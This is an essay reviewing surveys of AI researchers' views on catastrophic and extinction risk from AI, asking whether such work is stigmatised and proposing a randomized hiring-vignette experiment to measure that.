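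The respondents were less hostile than anecdotes about the field might suggest. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43 percent agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. This is a reasonable position, since a danger can deserve attention even if its loudest advocates exaggerate it.

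Field also ran an experiment that bears on Hobbhahn's advice. Respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random: an explanation of the risk by Russell, a dramatic account of the near future by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed readers' opinions. Readers rated Russell's the most convincing, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

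Some of the written comments mixed scorn with serious argument. One reader wrote that a text "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books", then objected to the forecast, arguing that putting as many transistors on a chip as there are neurons in a brain would not produce human intelligence.

### Evidence about stigma

All these studies mainly measure what researchers believe, what they know or how they react to a pitch. A few results come closer to measuring stigma. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 people how much concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said "almost entirely" and 44 percent said "to a large extent". The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) similarly reports that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, meaning they attribute its worries to ignorance.

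Many researchers therefore seem to look down on other people's fears about AI even though they think the risk of disaster is real. A researcher who assumes that people who warn of extinction do not understand AI might think less of a colleague who gave the same warning, which would be stigma by association. But neither survey asked about colleagues, and the public may well misunderstand AI.

Other answers suggest that respondents broadly approve of safety research. The share of AI Impacts respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023. Only 17 percent of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But "safety" covers much more than extinction, so someone who approves of research on reliable software could still ridicule research on extinction.

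AI Impacts also unintentionally collected indirect evidence about stigma. In 2022 it sent survey invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All the combinations had response rates of 8 or 9 percent before reminders. If researchers had strongly disliked being linked to these institutes, invitations with their logos should have had lower response rates.

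The organizations named in the text of the invitation made more difference. Invitations that named only Oxford did especially well, and those that named both Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Stigma could have caused this, but Katja Grace, who organized the survey, considered it noise because she had sent small batches and changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. Many recipients may not have known the institutes, and answering an anonymous survey is a much smaller commitment than hiring someone.

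### How old the answers are

Nearly all of this evidence dates from before the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in 2026. That September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

| Study | Date | Who answered | What it mainly measured |
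|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | February–March 2022 | 86 researchers, mostly graduate students | Reactions to arguments |
| Hobbhahn | Published in 2022 | 100 to 200 academics, mostly doctoral students | Reactions to different pitches |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 published researchers | Probabilities and priorities |
| Field | Published in January 2025 | 111 experts | Familiarity and beliefs |
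| UCL | Published in 2025 | Over 4,000 researchers | Worries and attitudes |

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Even those answers would now be two years old.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in November 2026 favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 percent of AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. This suggests that opinion has shifted, but the questions were different, so part of the increase could come from the wording. For example, a researcher might want faster progress in medical AI and a halt to the most powerful systems.

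Dramatic progress does not always make researchers more worried about extinction. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and respondents' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the median stayed at 5 percent.

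### The missing question

None of these studies reports asking researchers whether they would refuse to hire or promote someone for working on AI risk, the way one survey asked professors about tenure for colleagues who study UFOs. Gates asked interviewees what their colleagues would think, but in connection with AI policy. A survey could ask directly, "Would you vote against hiring or promoting someone because their main research was on the risk of human extinction from AI?" It should ask those who say yes for their reason, to distinguish professors who think the methods are weak from those who fear that the department will look foolish. It should also ask how respondents think their colleagues would vote, to find out whether researchers overestimate the hostility.

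People may not admit to prejudice when asked directly. A safer method would be to have respondents rate a job candidate who studies how to detect when AI systems deceive their users. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would read that the purpose of the research was to make products more reliable, and the other half that it was to prevent human extinction. The candidate's methods, publications and grants would be the same in both versions, so lower scores for the extinction version would show that the stated purpose had hurt the candidate.

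Such a test needs a large sample. It could reliably detect a gap of about 5 percentage points in willingness to hire with 2,778 respondents, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but only a gap of about 27 points or more with 111, as in Field's survey. Professors' answers matter most, because students and most company researchers do not vote on academic posts. If a fifth of the 2,778 were professors, the test could reliably detect a gap among them of about 12 points or more. AI Impacts already assigns many of its questions at random, so it could add this one to its next survey at little extra cost.
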